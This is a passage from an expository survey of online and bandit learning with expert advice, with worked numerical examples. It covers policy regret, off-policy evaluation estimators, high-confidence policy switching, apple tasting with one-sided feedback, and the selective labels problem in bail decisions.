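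*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposed a measure that captures this failure, called policy regret. It is the learner's total loss minus the loss it would have had if it had made one choice in every round, with everyone else reacting to that choice. In the example, policy regret is about 1,500. Auer and colleagues had already observed that their bounds hold when an opponent picks each round's rewards after seeing the learner's earlier draws. But they calculate regret with the opponent's reactions fixed as they were in the actual run, so it can be small even when policy regret is huge.

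No algorithm can guarantee small policy regret against every reaction. If ignoring the clerk once makes him careless for good, the learner can find this out only by ignoring him. The learner can do better if reactions wear off after a fixed number of rounds. It can then choose an advisor and stay with it for a block of rounds, so that only the start of each block suffers from earlier choices. Blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds are best and give a policy regret of the order of T^(2/3). At the service desk, a block would last about 22 requests. At worst, the clerk would be careless on the first request and careful on the other 21, which gives an error rate of about 7%. The learner would now see that he is better than the program. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that the exponent 2/3 cannot be improved, even when the losses depend only on the current choice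 and the one before it.

Blocks also help a learner who has to keep individual outcomes secret. A hospital, for example, may want to publish which treatments it chose without letting anyone work out how a particular patient fared. *Faster Rates for Private Adversarial Bandits* (Asi, Raman and Talwar, 2025) gave the first private algorithms for bandits with expert advice. They sum the losses in each block and add random noise before the learner uses them. One of the paper's three regret bounds is of the order of √(KT ln N) × ln(KT)/ε, where a smaller ε means stricter secrecy. Even at ε = 1, a loose setting, the extra factor ln(KT)/ε is more than 10 for the service desk.

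### Deferring to a changing pool

EXP4 gives each advisor a single weight for all cases and requires the same advisors in every round. Research on "learning to defer" drops the first restriction. A program learns which cases to answer itself and which to hand to each expert, such as a doctor or a larger model. Researchers usually train the program beforehand on examples that every expert has answered, and they assume that the same experts are always available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that learns from bandit feedback as it handles cases, while the available experts change.

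In each round, the program receives a case and a list of available experts. It scores each possible answer and each expert with a linear function of the case's features. In round t, it chooses an action at random with a probability of about t^(−1/3), and otherwise takes the action with the highest score. If it answers the case itself, it learns only whether the answer was right. If it defers to an expert, it learns whether the expert was right and what the consultation cost. It then adjusts the scores, using importance weighting to compensate for the feedback it did not receive. With only two possible actions, it can skip the importance weighting, because learning that one answer is wrong reveals the right one.

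The regret compares the program with the best fixed linear scoring rule, and it grows like T^(2/3). The proof assumes that one such rule is best in every round, as measured by the smoother loss function that the program trains on. The constants are also large, and include a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of possible answers plus the number of experts. With four answers and three experts, this factor raises T^(2/3) for a run of 100,000 rounds from about 2,150 to about 40,000.

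Dang and colleagues also prove a faster √T rate, but under a condition that almost removes the reason to defer. They give each possible answer a score equal to its probability of being right, and each available expert a score of 1 minus its average cost, where a cost of 1 is as bad as a wrong answer. One action must hold at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score in every round, which is 99% for a run of 10,000 rounds. Because the answers' scores add up to 1, no expert can hold more than half of the total. In a run of that length, the condition can be met only if one answer is nearly certain to be right and the available experts' scores add up to about 0.01 or less. Every available expert must then be almost always wrong, or so expensive that consulting it is about as bad as a wrong answer. The researchers describe the condition as a theoretical regime and do not claim that their experiments meet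 it.

In the main experiment, the program sorted 100,000 news stories into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories and guessed on the others. The experts' knowledge shifted until each knew the two categories it had started by guessing on, and their availability also shifted. The program still sent most cases to experts who got them right, and its accuracy rose during the shift. About 6,100 of its choices were random by design. The program set the size of its adjustments by a different rule from the one in the proofs, so the regret bounds do not cover this result. On images that human volunteers had labelled, it had a lower loss than a method that defers according to the classifier's confidence.

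The theory allows cases, costs and availability to change in any way from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the program makes its first random choice. It therefore doesn't cover a doctor who loses her skill at reading scans because the program has stopped sending her any.

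## Judging advisors from records of past decisions

EXP4 can score advisors fairly because it draws every action itself and knows the probability of each draw. Often, though, someone else has already made the decisions. A hospital may have ten years of treatment records and want to know how the same patients would have fared if a new program had chosen their treatments. Estimating an advisor's results from someone else's decisions is called off-policy evaluation. The rule that made the recorded decisions, including the probability it gave each action, is called the logging policy.

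Suppose a chatbot service runs ten language models. In a trial, its software picked one at random for each of 10,000 questions, and each user marked the answer as helpful (a loss of 0) or unhelpful (a loss of 1). The service wants to judge a new advisor, a program that names one model for each question. The advisor's choice matches the recorded one for about 1,000 questions, and nobody knows how its choices would have done on the rest.

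### Four estimators

Each record contains the question, the action taken, its loss, and p, the probability that the logging policy would take that action. The record's weight, w, is 1/p if the advisor would have taken the same action and 0 if not. If the advisor divides its recommendation among several actions, w is the probability it gives to the logged action, divided by p. In the trial, every matching record has a weight of 10.

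Inverse propensity scoring, or IPS, applies EXP4's importance weighting to old records. With n records, the estimated loss rate is

IPS = sum of (w × loss) / n.

Each matching record stands for itself and nine others, so if users disliked 300 of the 1,000 matching answers, the estimate is 300 × 10 / 10,000, or 0.30. IPS is right on average if the recorded probabilities are correct and every action the advisor names had some chance of being taken.

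IPS is noisy when p is small. In the example, a record contributes 10 with probability 0.03 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.03 × 100 − 0.3², or 2.91. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(2.91/10,000), about 0.017. If the service had seen the outcome of every recommendation, the standard error would have been √(0.21/10,000), about 0.0046. IPS would need about 139,000 random records to match that. If the service estimates the rate of helpful answers instead, the standard error rises to about 0.026, because helpful answers are more common and each one enters the sum as 10.

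Self-normalised IPS, or SNIPS, divides by the sum of the weights:

SNIPS = sum of (w × loss) / sum of w.

Suppose the software's picks happen to match the advisor's 1,050 times, and users dislike 315 of those answers. IPS gives 0.315, although the failure rate among the matches is still 30%. SNIPS gives 0.30. The standard error of SNIPS in the example is 0.0145, whether one counts losses or successes, but it has a small bias, which disappears as records accumulate.

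The direct method, or DM, fits a model f that predicts the loss of any action in any case, and averages its predictions for the advisor's actions:

DM = sum of f(case, advisor's action) / n.

Scoring the advisor with a model's predictions uses all 10,000 questions and no weights, so the estimate has little noise. It is biased if the model wrongly predicts the results of the advisor's actions, and more records will not remove this bias if the model has the wrong form. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), Dudík, Erhan and colleagues point out that the model is usually fitted without regard to the advisor, so it may be most accurate about actions the advisor would never take.

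The doubly robust estimator, or DR, starts from the model and corrects it wherever the records allow:

DR = sum of [f(case, advisor's action) + w × (loss − f(case, logged action))] / n.

If the model always predicts 0.25 and the matching records have an average loss of 0.30, each match adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 on average. Spread over ten records, that adds 0.05 and raises the estimate to 0.30. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of DR is the model's error multiplied by the relative error in the probabilities, averaged over the advisor's choices. The bias is therefore zero if either the model or the probabilities are right. The next table gives the average estimate when the true loss rate is 0.30, the model always predicts 0.25, and the log records each probability as 0.125 instead of 0.10.

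| Estimator | Only the probabilities wrong | Only the model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| SNIPS | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DM | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DR | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

SNIPS gives a good estimate here only because the error is the same in every record and cancels. If the log overstated the probabilities only for difficult questions, SNIPS would be biased too.

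A good model also reduces the noise in DR. If the model always predicts 0.30, the standard error is 0.0145, the same as for SNIPS. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model correctly predicts that the advisor's choices fail on 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones, the standard error falls to 0.0124. It would fall to 0.0046 only if the model predicted every outcome correctly, because the weights multiply any randomness the model can't predict.

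All four estimators assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. This assumption fails if a clerk acted on something he never wrote down.

### When a few records carry most of the weight

Suppose the software gave the advisor's choice a 50% chance on easy questions and a 5% chance on hard ones, instead of picking uniformly. The advisor's choices fail on 10% of the easy half and 50% of the hard half, so the true loss rate is still 0.30. About 2,750 records now match, but 250 of them have a weight of 20 and the rest a weight of 2.

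The effective sample size measures how much such a log is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / sum of w².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. In the uniform trial, it is 1,000, the number of matches. Here it is about 909, although there are almost three times as many matches. It is a rough guide because it ignores the losses, and in this example the heavily weighted questions also have the most variable results.

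The standard error of IPS in this log is 0.0224, and that of SNIPS is 0.0174. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that another correction does at least as well as SNIPS once there are enough records. It subtracts a fixed baseline β from every loss before weighting and adds it back at the end, like DR with a constant prediction. SNIPS behaves almost as if β were the advisor's true loss rate, 0.30, but the best β here is 0.48 because the records with large weights have higher losses. Using the best β lowers the standard error only slightly, from 0.0174 to 0.0165. In the uniform trial, the best β is 0.30, so the two methods tie.

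Clipping reduces noise by lowering any weight above a set maximum, say 10, to that maximum. With 10,000 records, it reduces the standard error of IPS from 0.0224 to 0.0115, but the hard questions then count for half of what they should, and the average estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.175. This bias far outweighs the reduction in noise. With 100 records there is more noise to remove, and clipping reduces the typical total error from 0.22 to 0.17. Clipping also underestimates the losses of an advisor who recommends things the logger rarely tried. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) reviews a related method that uses the direct method for records with large weights, which also reduces noise but adds some bias.

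### Measured comparisons

Dudík and colleagues compared inverse propensity scoring (IPS), the direct method (DM) and the doubly robust method (DR) on nine public classification datasets with 4 to 26 classes. For each example, they revealed the result for one randomly chosen class and hid the rest, repeating this 500 times. DM had by far the largest bias. IPS and DR were right on average, and DR had the smaller typical error. The test favoured the two weighted methods, IPS and DR, because the researchers knew the exact probability of picking each class.

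Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, tested DR on simulated marketing messages. Each user belonged to one of five groups, and a message that matched the user's group succeeded 40% of the time, against 15% for any other. Sending everyone the matching message therefore doubles the success rate of random sending, a gain of 100%. DR estimated the gain at 104%. The evaluation used 18,000 records, of which about 3,600 matched, so the four-point difference is about one standard error. A 2% improvement would have been too small to detect in the same log. The researchers, who work at an online marketplace, warn that a carelessly computed confidence interval can make every candidate policy look significantly better when none is.

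When the advisor is a language model, an evaluator can run it again on a stored prompt and get the answer that the user never saw, so only the user's rating is missing. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) used this to compare six ways of predicting the ratings. It simulated logs in which users choose the model themselves, which biases a prediction fitted to the log alone. A small randomised experiment removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise, so most of the six methods combine the two sources. No method was best throughout the summarising and coding benchmarks. The ranking depended on how many randomised ratings were available and how well the patterns in the log matched the quality that the evaluator cared about. A method that used the experiment to correct the log's predictions was competitive, but a variant that also pooled the two sources when fitting the correction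 often did badly on summaries.

### Actions that the records never show

Overlap is the condition that every action an advisor would recommend had some chance of being taken in the recorded data. Without it, no estimator can evaluate the advisor from the records alone. If the chatbot service always followed advisor A, its records contain no outcomes for advisor B's recommendations wherever the two differ.

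Suppose B agrees with A on 60% of the questions, and users dislike 20% of those shared answers. A's overall loss rate is 0.25. The shared answers contribute 0.12 to B's loss rate, and the other 40% of questions could contribute anything from 0 to 0.40, so B's loss rate is between 0.12 and 0.52. IPS gives 0.12 because it counts every unseen answer as perfect, and SNIPS gives 0.20 because it gives the unseen answers the same loss rate as the shared ones. Both make B look better than A, although the records contain no feedback on the answers where B differs from A. Applying IPS to helpful answers instead counts every unseen answer as a failure and gives B a loss rate of 0.52.

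IPS leaves out the average result of the unsupported actions, as Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026) explain in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*. DR fills in the missing part with a model's predictions, so its bias depends on how wrong the model is about actions missing from its training data. A range such as 0.12 to 0.52 is less convenient than a single number, but it doesn't depend on those predictions.

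Knowledge of the problem can narrow the range. At the service desk of the earlier sections, exactly one department can handle each request, so when A and B disagree and A is right, B must be wrong. If the same numbers came from that desk, such cases would make up 0.27 of all requests. B's loss rate would then be at least 0.39, and the desk should keep A.

In many records, the logger always did the same thing in the same situation. Clinical guidelines may forbid a drug for some patients, and a company's software usually shows the option with the highest score. Natsubori and colleagues add records from elsewhere, for example from similar hospitals that did use the drug. They split the expected result into a part that the similar hospitals share, which weighting can estimate, and a part specific to the one hospital, which a model has to estimate. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses patients' earlier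 condition instead. Suppose a hospital never gives a drug to patients with a fever. Among patients who looked alike last week, some have a fever today and some do not, so some got the drug. The method therefore computes its weights from last week's condition. It is unbiased only if the model's error doesn't depend on today's condition among patients who had the same condition last week and got the same treatment. That may well be false for a drug that is dangerous in a fever.

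### Switching only on strong evidence

A learner who already has a tolerable advisor has reason to be careful about a new one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, replace the estimate of the new advisor's success with a lower bound that is wrong with probability at most δ. They multiply each recorded success by its weight and reduce any product above a cap c to c. Removing high values can only lower an average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In its simplest form it is

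m − √(2v ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where m and v are the average and the variance of the capped products. To avoid choosing c in hindsight, they pick it on a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

Suppose the chatbot service's old advisor succeeds 65% of the time and the new one has an estimated success rate of 70%. With 10,000 random records, a cap of 10 and δ of 5%, the lower bound for the new advisor is 0.70 − 0.069 − 0.009, or about 0.62. This is below 0.65, so the service keeps the old advisor. It would need about 22,500 records for a 50% chance of passing the test. If it could see the result of every recommendation, it would need only about 930.

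The cap matters far more when an advisor makes a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. The researchers simulated a car that has too little power to climb a hill directly, with 20 decisions in each run and scores between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted score was about 2.5 billion, but the largest in 100,000 runs was about 316. The average was 0.191, and their 95% lower bound was 0.154. A standard bound that depends on the largest possible value gave −5,831,000.

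*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same researchers, turns the bound into a rule for switching policies. The algorithm uses a fifth of the records to find one promising candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate's lower bound falls below a level set by the user, such as the old policy's performance, the algorithm proposes no change. Separate test data matter because the candidate that looks best out of many may only have been lucky on the records used to choose it. If the learner tested eight bad advisors on the same records, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 40%.

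Thomas and colleagues say that the guarantee requires more data than ordinary learning methods do. In their simulations with skewed data, the bound never failed. A 95% bound may fail 5% of the time, so theirs is stricter than necessary. They also offer approximate tests that need less data. In the example, a t-test would reduce the number of records needed from 22,500 to about 7,000, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed, which can be false when a few records have large weights.

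Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. The 2015 paper limited the chance of ever accepting a bad policy to 2δ, however many times the user ran the algorithm. In a 2017 correction, Thomas replaced this limit with k × δ for k rounds. Twelve monthly tests at 5% could therefore carry up to a 60% chance of accepting a bad policy at least once. To keep the total at 5%, the service would have to run each test at about 0.4%, which would raise the number of records needed from 22,500 to about 37,700.

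### Choosing the logging policy in advance

Someone who expects to evaluate advisors later can choose the logging probabilities with that in mind. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which probabilities minimise the error of IPS. If the designer knows neither the advisors nor the success rates, choosing uniformly at random is best against the worst case. If the designer knows one advisor but not the success rates, the best choice is to follow that advisor. If both are known, each action should get a probability proportional to

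(probability the advisor gives it) × √(its success rate).

In one example, two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time. The best way to evaluate an advisor who recommends the better action with probability 0.9 is to take that action about 96% of the time. For an advisor who recommends it with probability 0.1, the best rate is 25%. Choosing actions at these rates estimates the advisor's value at least as precisely as following the advisor would, and produces at least as many successes during the evaluation. The rates favour good actions only because the evaluator is counting successes. If the evaluator applies inverse propensity scoring (IPS) to losses instead, the formula uses the square root of the failure rate and favours bad actions.

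When there are several advisors, the formula uses the square root of the average squared probability across advisors in place of the single advisor's probability. If each advisor names a single action, this is the square root of the share who name that action. Suppose nine of ten advisors recommend A, one recommends B, and the actions are about equally good. The logger should then take A about 75% of the time and B about 25%, so that the advisor who recommends B gets a fair test.

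The gains over uniform logging are largest when there are many actions. In a simulation with 10,000 items to recommend, the advisor chose among the ten best. A logger that chose among the ten items with the highest predicted success rates needed 1,000 records to match the precision of 100,000 uniform ones, even though the predictions were slightly inaccurate. The predictions still have to be reasonably good, and Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling them towards their average when they are uncertain. A logger that takes only ten items also loses overlap with any advisor who would choose others.

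### When the logger or the advisor was learning

Many logs come from a system that was learning, so its choices depended on earlier results. Suppose a learner tries an advisor whose recommendations fail half the time. It drops the advisor if the first recommendation fails, and otherwise tries a second. The record shows one failure in one attempt half the time, one failure in two attempts a quarter of the time, and no failures in two attempts a quarter of the time. The recorded failure rate averages 62.5%, because the learner stops collecting data after an initial failure but collects more after an initial success.

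Dividing by the probability each action had when it was chosen corrects the average, as long as no probability falls to 0. Dudík and colleagues also prove an error bound for DR that holds when the logger adapts. With weights of at most 10 and a constant prediction of 0.30, the bound places the estimate from 10,000 records within about 0.06 of the truth with 95% probability. The usual interval for a fixed logger is about half as wide, but its justification assumes independent records. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) mentions separate research on intervals that are valid for adaptive data.

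A logging system that adapts over time can also lose overlap gradually. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) evaluates the final version of a tutoring system on records from all its versions. The IPS estimate was below the reference value of 1.981, and the SNIPS estimate was above it. The early versions had assigned much easier exercises, so their records had tiny weights. IPS still counted those records in its denominator, while SNIPS relied almost entirely on the late rounds, where the results were good. If the early versions had given every exercise a reasonable chance, the weights in each round would have averaged about 1. An average far below 1 is a warning that the records hardly cover what the advisor would do.

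If the logger changed for reasons unrelated to the results, pooling the records from before and after the change can increase the effective sample size. Suppose one program made 5,000 decisions and took the advisor's action 50% of the time, then its replacement made 5,000 decisions on similar cases and took the advisor's action 1% of the time. Only the records where the program took the advisor's action count. Dividing each of these by its own program's probability gives weights of 2 and 100, and an effective sample size of about 196. Dividing them all by the average probability, 25.5%, gives equal weights of about 3.9 and an effective sample size of about 2,550.

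An advisor may itself learn over time, but the four estimators evaluate only fixed advisors, so they cannot show how fast one would improve. Lee and colleagues use a method called replay, which goes in order through a log of choices made uniformly at random and asks the learning advisor for its choice in each case. If that choice matches the record, the advisor sees the loss and learns from it, and otherwise the method skips the record. With ten models to choose from, 10,000 records give about 1,000 rounds, so an advisor that needs 1,000 rounds to become good would spend the whole replay learning.

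## When only one of two decisions reveals the outcome

A lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only by granting the loan. EXP4 does not work here without modification, because it needs the loss of whichever action the learner took, and refusing a loan reveals no loss.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, called this problem apple tasting. A sorter in a packing plant judges apples by their looks and can check a judgement only by biting into the apple. The plant can't sell a good apple with a bite in it, but if the sorter lets a bad apple through untasted, it goes to market and the sorter never learns it was bad. Accepting an advisor's recommendation to proceed is like tasting, because the decision-maker finds out whether the recommendation was right only by following it.

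The camera dealer that tests only the cameras it buys has the same problem, which partial monitoring theory classifies as easy. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out that an acceptance reveals more than bandit feedback does, because it shows the losses from both accepting and rejecting.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications, and eight advisors each recommend granting or refusing every one. The lender loses one point for granting a loan that ends in default (a wrong acceptance) or for refusing a borrower who would have repaid (a wrong refusal).

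### How a good advisor can lose the learner for ever

Suppose first that a lender has a single advisor, and that borrowers repay 75% of the loans he recommends. The lender should always accept his recommendations, but it doesn't know the repayment rate. It accepts them until his failures outnumber his successes, and then refuses them until his record improves. The record cannot improve, because the lender never learns whether a refused loan would have been repaid.

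Let u be the probability that the advisor's failures ever outnumber his successes. The first loan he recommends fails with probability 1/4, which immediately puts failures ahead. If it succeeds, his failures must first draw level with his successes and then exceed them, which has probability u². So u = 1/4 + (3/4)u², which gives u = 1/3. In a third of all runs, the lender eventually refuses a good advisor for ever. Each refusal loses half a point more on average than accepting would, so such a run of 10,000 recommendations loses about 5,000 extra points. The average over all runs is about 1,670.

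Accepting his first ten recommendations regardless of the results lowers the chance to 4.6%. If borrowers repay only 55% of the loans he recommends, the chance without a trial period is 82%, but in that case the lender loses only a tenth of a point per refusal.

Early good luck does not have the same lasting effect, because a lender who overrates a bad advisor keeps accepting his recommendations and lowers the rating as loans default. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this asymmetry the "hot stove effect" and offered it as an explanation for why people and organisations look averse to risk and change.

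In bandit research, a "greedy" learner always takes the option with the best record. In a small example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), it gets stuck on the worse of two options with probability 1/4. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that any algorithm that gives each option a fixed, narrow margin of doubt can also fail, whether it uses that margin optimistically or pessimistically. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) identifies exactly which problems greedy learning solves in the long run and shows that they are all easy for any reasonable algorithm.

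Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, proved a similar result for a learner that predicts outcomes from features, as a lender might. In their theorem, one case in ten belongs to a group that shares no features with the rest, and the group's true value is only just good enough to accept. Even after a random trial sample, the learner's estimate for this group falls below the cutoff with a constant probability. The learner then never accepts anyone from the group again, and it can't correct the estimate using other people's outcomes. The loss per round is small because the group is close to the cutoff, but it continues indefinitely. They warn that such a lender could put a minority group at a lasting disadvantage.

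Their remedy adds a bonus to each prediction, and the bonus is larger when the learner has seen fewer similar cases. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average loss falls to ε after about 1/ε² rounds, compared with about 1/ε³ for a learner that accepts everyone for a trial period and then stops learning. When ε is 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Accepting against one's own prediction

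Helmbold and colleagues found a general method that turns an ordinary learner, designed for full feedback, into one that can work with one-sided feedback. Each round has four steps:

1. Ask the ordinary learner whether it would accept the item.
2. If it would accept, accept.
3. If it would refuse, accept anyway with a small probability p, and otherwise refuse.
4. After an acceptance, give the outcome to the ordinary learner so that it can update. After a refusal, leave it as it was.

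The method assumes a "realizable" problem, meaning that one of the candidate advisors or rules is always right. With full feedback, the ordinary learner then makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances and M₋ wrong refusals, no matter how long it runs.

The new learner makes at most M₊ wrong acceptances on the ordinary learner's say-so, and the forced acceptances add at most pT more on average. Wrong refusals can repeat, because the ordinary learner does not find out about its error until a forced acceptance exposes it. That takes 1/p attempts on average, and there are at most M₋ such errors to expose, so wrong refusals come to at most M₋/p. The total is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives

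expected mistakes ≤ M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

For the eight advisors, the ordinary learner can take a vote of the remaining advisors, accept if at least half say "grant", and dismiss every advisor who turns out wrong. It makes at most three wrong acceptances and two wrong refusals. The lender should therefore grant about 1.4% of the loans that the vote rejects, which gives at most 286 expected mistakes.

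Forced acceptances also help the lender with the single advisor. If the lender accepts 2% of the recommendations it would otherwise refuse, it takes about 100 rounds on average to start trusting him again after a bad start, and its average extra loss falls from about 1,670 points to about 25. If the advisor is bad and borrowers repay only 25% of the loans he recommends, the lender loses about 100 points over the run by accepting the same 2%.

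A possible wrong acceptance adds one point to the bound, but the first possible wrong refusal adds 2√T, or 200 points here. It is therefore better to tilt the vote towards accepting. The table shows this for 1,000 advisors, one of whom is always right.

| Accept if the remaining advisors who say "grant" number | M₊ | M₋ | Forced acceptance rate | Limit on expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
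| at least half | 9 | 8 | 2.8% | 575 |
| at least a tenth | 49 | 2 | 1.4% | 332 |
| at least one | 999 | 0 | 0 | 999 |

The last rule never wrongly refuses a loan, because the perfect advisor recommends every good one. Each wrong acceptance removes at least one advisor. With only eight advisors, this rule makes at most seven mistakes and needs no forced acceptances, so it is far better than the vote.

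Usually no advisor is always right. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) adapts EXP4 to that case. The adapted algorithm, EXP4.AT, accepts an application with a probability close to the share of the weight held by advisors who recommend granting the loan, but never below a fixed minimum. It updates every advisor's weight only after an acceptance, using the losses of both decisions divided by that probability. Its regret is at most 3√(T ln N). For the lender, this bound is 433, compared with 102 for Hedge with full feedback. The minimum probability is about 1%, so the lender grants at least about 100 loans even if all eight advisors reject every application.

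These guarantees hold even for the worst possible sequence of items, and ordinary sequences may be easier. Jiang and colleagues mention that Sculley tried the Helmbold method on spam filtering, where a filter gets feedback only on the mail it delivers, and found it less effective than a simple greedy filter.

### Three rates, and what decides between them

The number of advisors is not a useful measure when there are infinitely many candidate rules, as there are if a rule can depend on any feature in any way. The usual measure of such a set is its Littlestone dimension, L, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic learner when the learner gets full feedback and one of the rules is always right.

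With one-sided feedback, two sets of rules with the same L can lead to quite different numbers of mistakes. Suppose the camera dealer knows that exactly one brand is bad, out of an unlimited number. It buys everything until a camera turns out broken, so it makes at most one mistake. If exactly one brand is good instead, L is still 1, but the dealer can no longer guarantee so few mistakes. An opponent can offer one brand 100 times in a row, then another 100 times, and so on. If the dealer is likely to try a brand within its 100 offers, the opponent makes that brand bad, and the dealer probably wastes a purchase. Otherwise the opponent makes it the good one, and the dealer probably misses 100 good cameras. A sensible dealer refuses each brand until it has come up 100 times and then buys one camera. Over 10,000 offers, Raman and colleagues' bound for this strategy is 201 mistakes.

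Their measure for the difference is the effective width, W. In plain terms, W − 1 is the smallest number of wrong refusals to which a full-feedback learner can limit itself while also keeping its wrong acceptances below some fixed number. It is 0 for the dealer with one bad brand and 1 for the dealer with one good brand. W determines how fast the expected mistakes must grow in the realizable case:

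| Effective width | Growth of mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | constant | all brands good except one |
| 2 or more, but finite | √T | all brands bad except one |
| infinite | T | good if a score is above an unknown cutoff |

In the last example, the opponent always offers a score between the highest one known to be bad and the lowest one known to be good, so the learner can never be sure. With full feedback, mistakes either stay below a constant or grow linearly with T, so there is no √T class. Every finite set of rules has W = 1, although the constant bound on mistakes can be large (999 in the earlier table).

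Helmbold and colleagues asked in *Apple Tasting* (2000), the journal version of their paper, what happens if no rule is perfect. Raman and colleagues answered that L does determine the rate in that case. The best achievable regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T). For L = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 35 and 910.

### Fixed rules, chosen orders and prior beliefs

Most of these methods accept at random, because an opponent could exploit a fixed schedule such as granting every fiftieth rejected loan. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gave the first deterministic method that works in general, settling an open question. Like the dealer's count of refused offers, it gives more weight to an advisor whose recommendations the learner keeps refusing, until the learner has to test one. In the realizable case, the number of mistakes grows at most like √(LT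 log T), so avoiding randomness adds few mistakes. It adds many more if the best rule makes k mistakes. For sets of rules in the √T class, the randomised rate is then about k + √T and the deterministic rate about √(kT). With k = 100 and 10,000 rounds, these are 200 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of the items, as a company does when it picks which applicants to interview next. If an unknown cutoff score separates good loans from bad ones, the lender can start with the highest score and work down until the first default, which is its only mistake. When someone else picks the order, mistakes on the same problem can grow in proportion to T. Choosing the order helps little when one brand is good and all others are bad, since the dealer still has to find the good one. In the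 realizable case, the number of mistakes over n items follows one of four rates: constant, growing without limit but no faster than log n, roughly √n, or proportional to n.

A lender with some prior knowledge can use Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one set of parameter values at random from its current beliefs and acts as if they were true. While the learner is uncertain, some draws favour accepting, so it explores without a separate rule. For items with d features, *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) gives a regret bound that grows like √(dT log T), while the best earlier bound for a method based on confidence limits grows like d² log(T) √T. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, these expressions come to about 960 and 92,000, but they leave out constants, and the first bound is an average over the prior beliefs while the second holds for every true parameter value.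 In the paper's simulations, a practical approximation of Thompson sampling also outperformed the older methods.

Recent work applies apple tasting to AI systems. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* tests two further algorithms on choosing between cheaper and more expensive language models. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) treats an assistant's decision to store a fact about its user as apple tasting. The assistant never learns whether a discarded fact would have been useful. Evidence about a stored fact comes late, and until then the assistant can't tell whether the fact is useful.

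### When a wrong acceptance is too expensive

Whether high stakes help or hinder learning depends on which decision reveals the outcome. One of Grant and Leslie's examples is a company that looks for credit card fraud and learns the truth only about the transactions it investigates. If an investigation costs 1 and a missed fraud costs 20, the company should investigate any transaction with more than a 5% chance of fraud. If a missed fraud costs 100, the threshold falls to 1%, so the company investigates more transactions and learns more.

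For the lender, by contrast, the informative decision is the risky one. Suppose a default costs C times as much as a missed good loan. The forced acceptances then add CpT to the loss, the best p falls to √(M₋/(CT)), and the bound becomes C × M₊ + 2√(C × T × M₋). With the eight advisors and their vote, the bound passes 10,000 once C is about 750. The guarantee is useless beyond that point, because a lender who refuses everybody can't lose more than 10,000. The rule that grants a loan whenever any remaining advisor supports it makes at most seven wrong acceptances, so its guarantee stays useful until C is about 1,430.

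A better voting rule would not remove the difficulty, because the lender can discover that an advisor was wrong to say "grant" only by granting a bad loan. The loans that the method forces the lender to grant are also the ones the lender has most reason to refuse. If the advisors reject an application because they fear a fraud that would bankrupt the lender, the method still grants it with probability p.

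*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that most research on sequential decisions, including the usual regret bounds, assumes that errors are recoverable. If the loss from any single action is limited, a learner can try every action occasionally and recover from its mistakes. The paper drops that limit and studies a learner that has no one to ask for help and can do irreparable harm with a single action. In the lender's formula, p shrinks towards 0 as C grows, and at p = 0 the lender never corrects a wrong refusal.

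## Judging advisors when earlier decision-makers chose which outcomes were seen

A lender can set up forced acceptances before it starts lending, but a court evaluating a new advisor often has only its old files. At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. If the judge releases the defendant, the file later shows whether police made a new arrest, but if the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out what would have happened. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. The labels are the outcomes, and they are selective because earlier decisions determined which ones were recorded. The same happens when a company turns down a job applicant.

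*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that judges in real bail cases set an amount of money, and that defendants who pay it go home with a financial reason to return for trial. Those who cannot pay may stay in jail. The next few examples simplify this by having the judge either hold or release each person.

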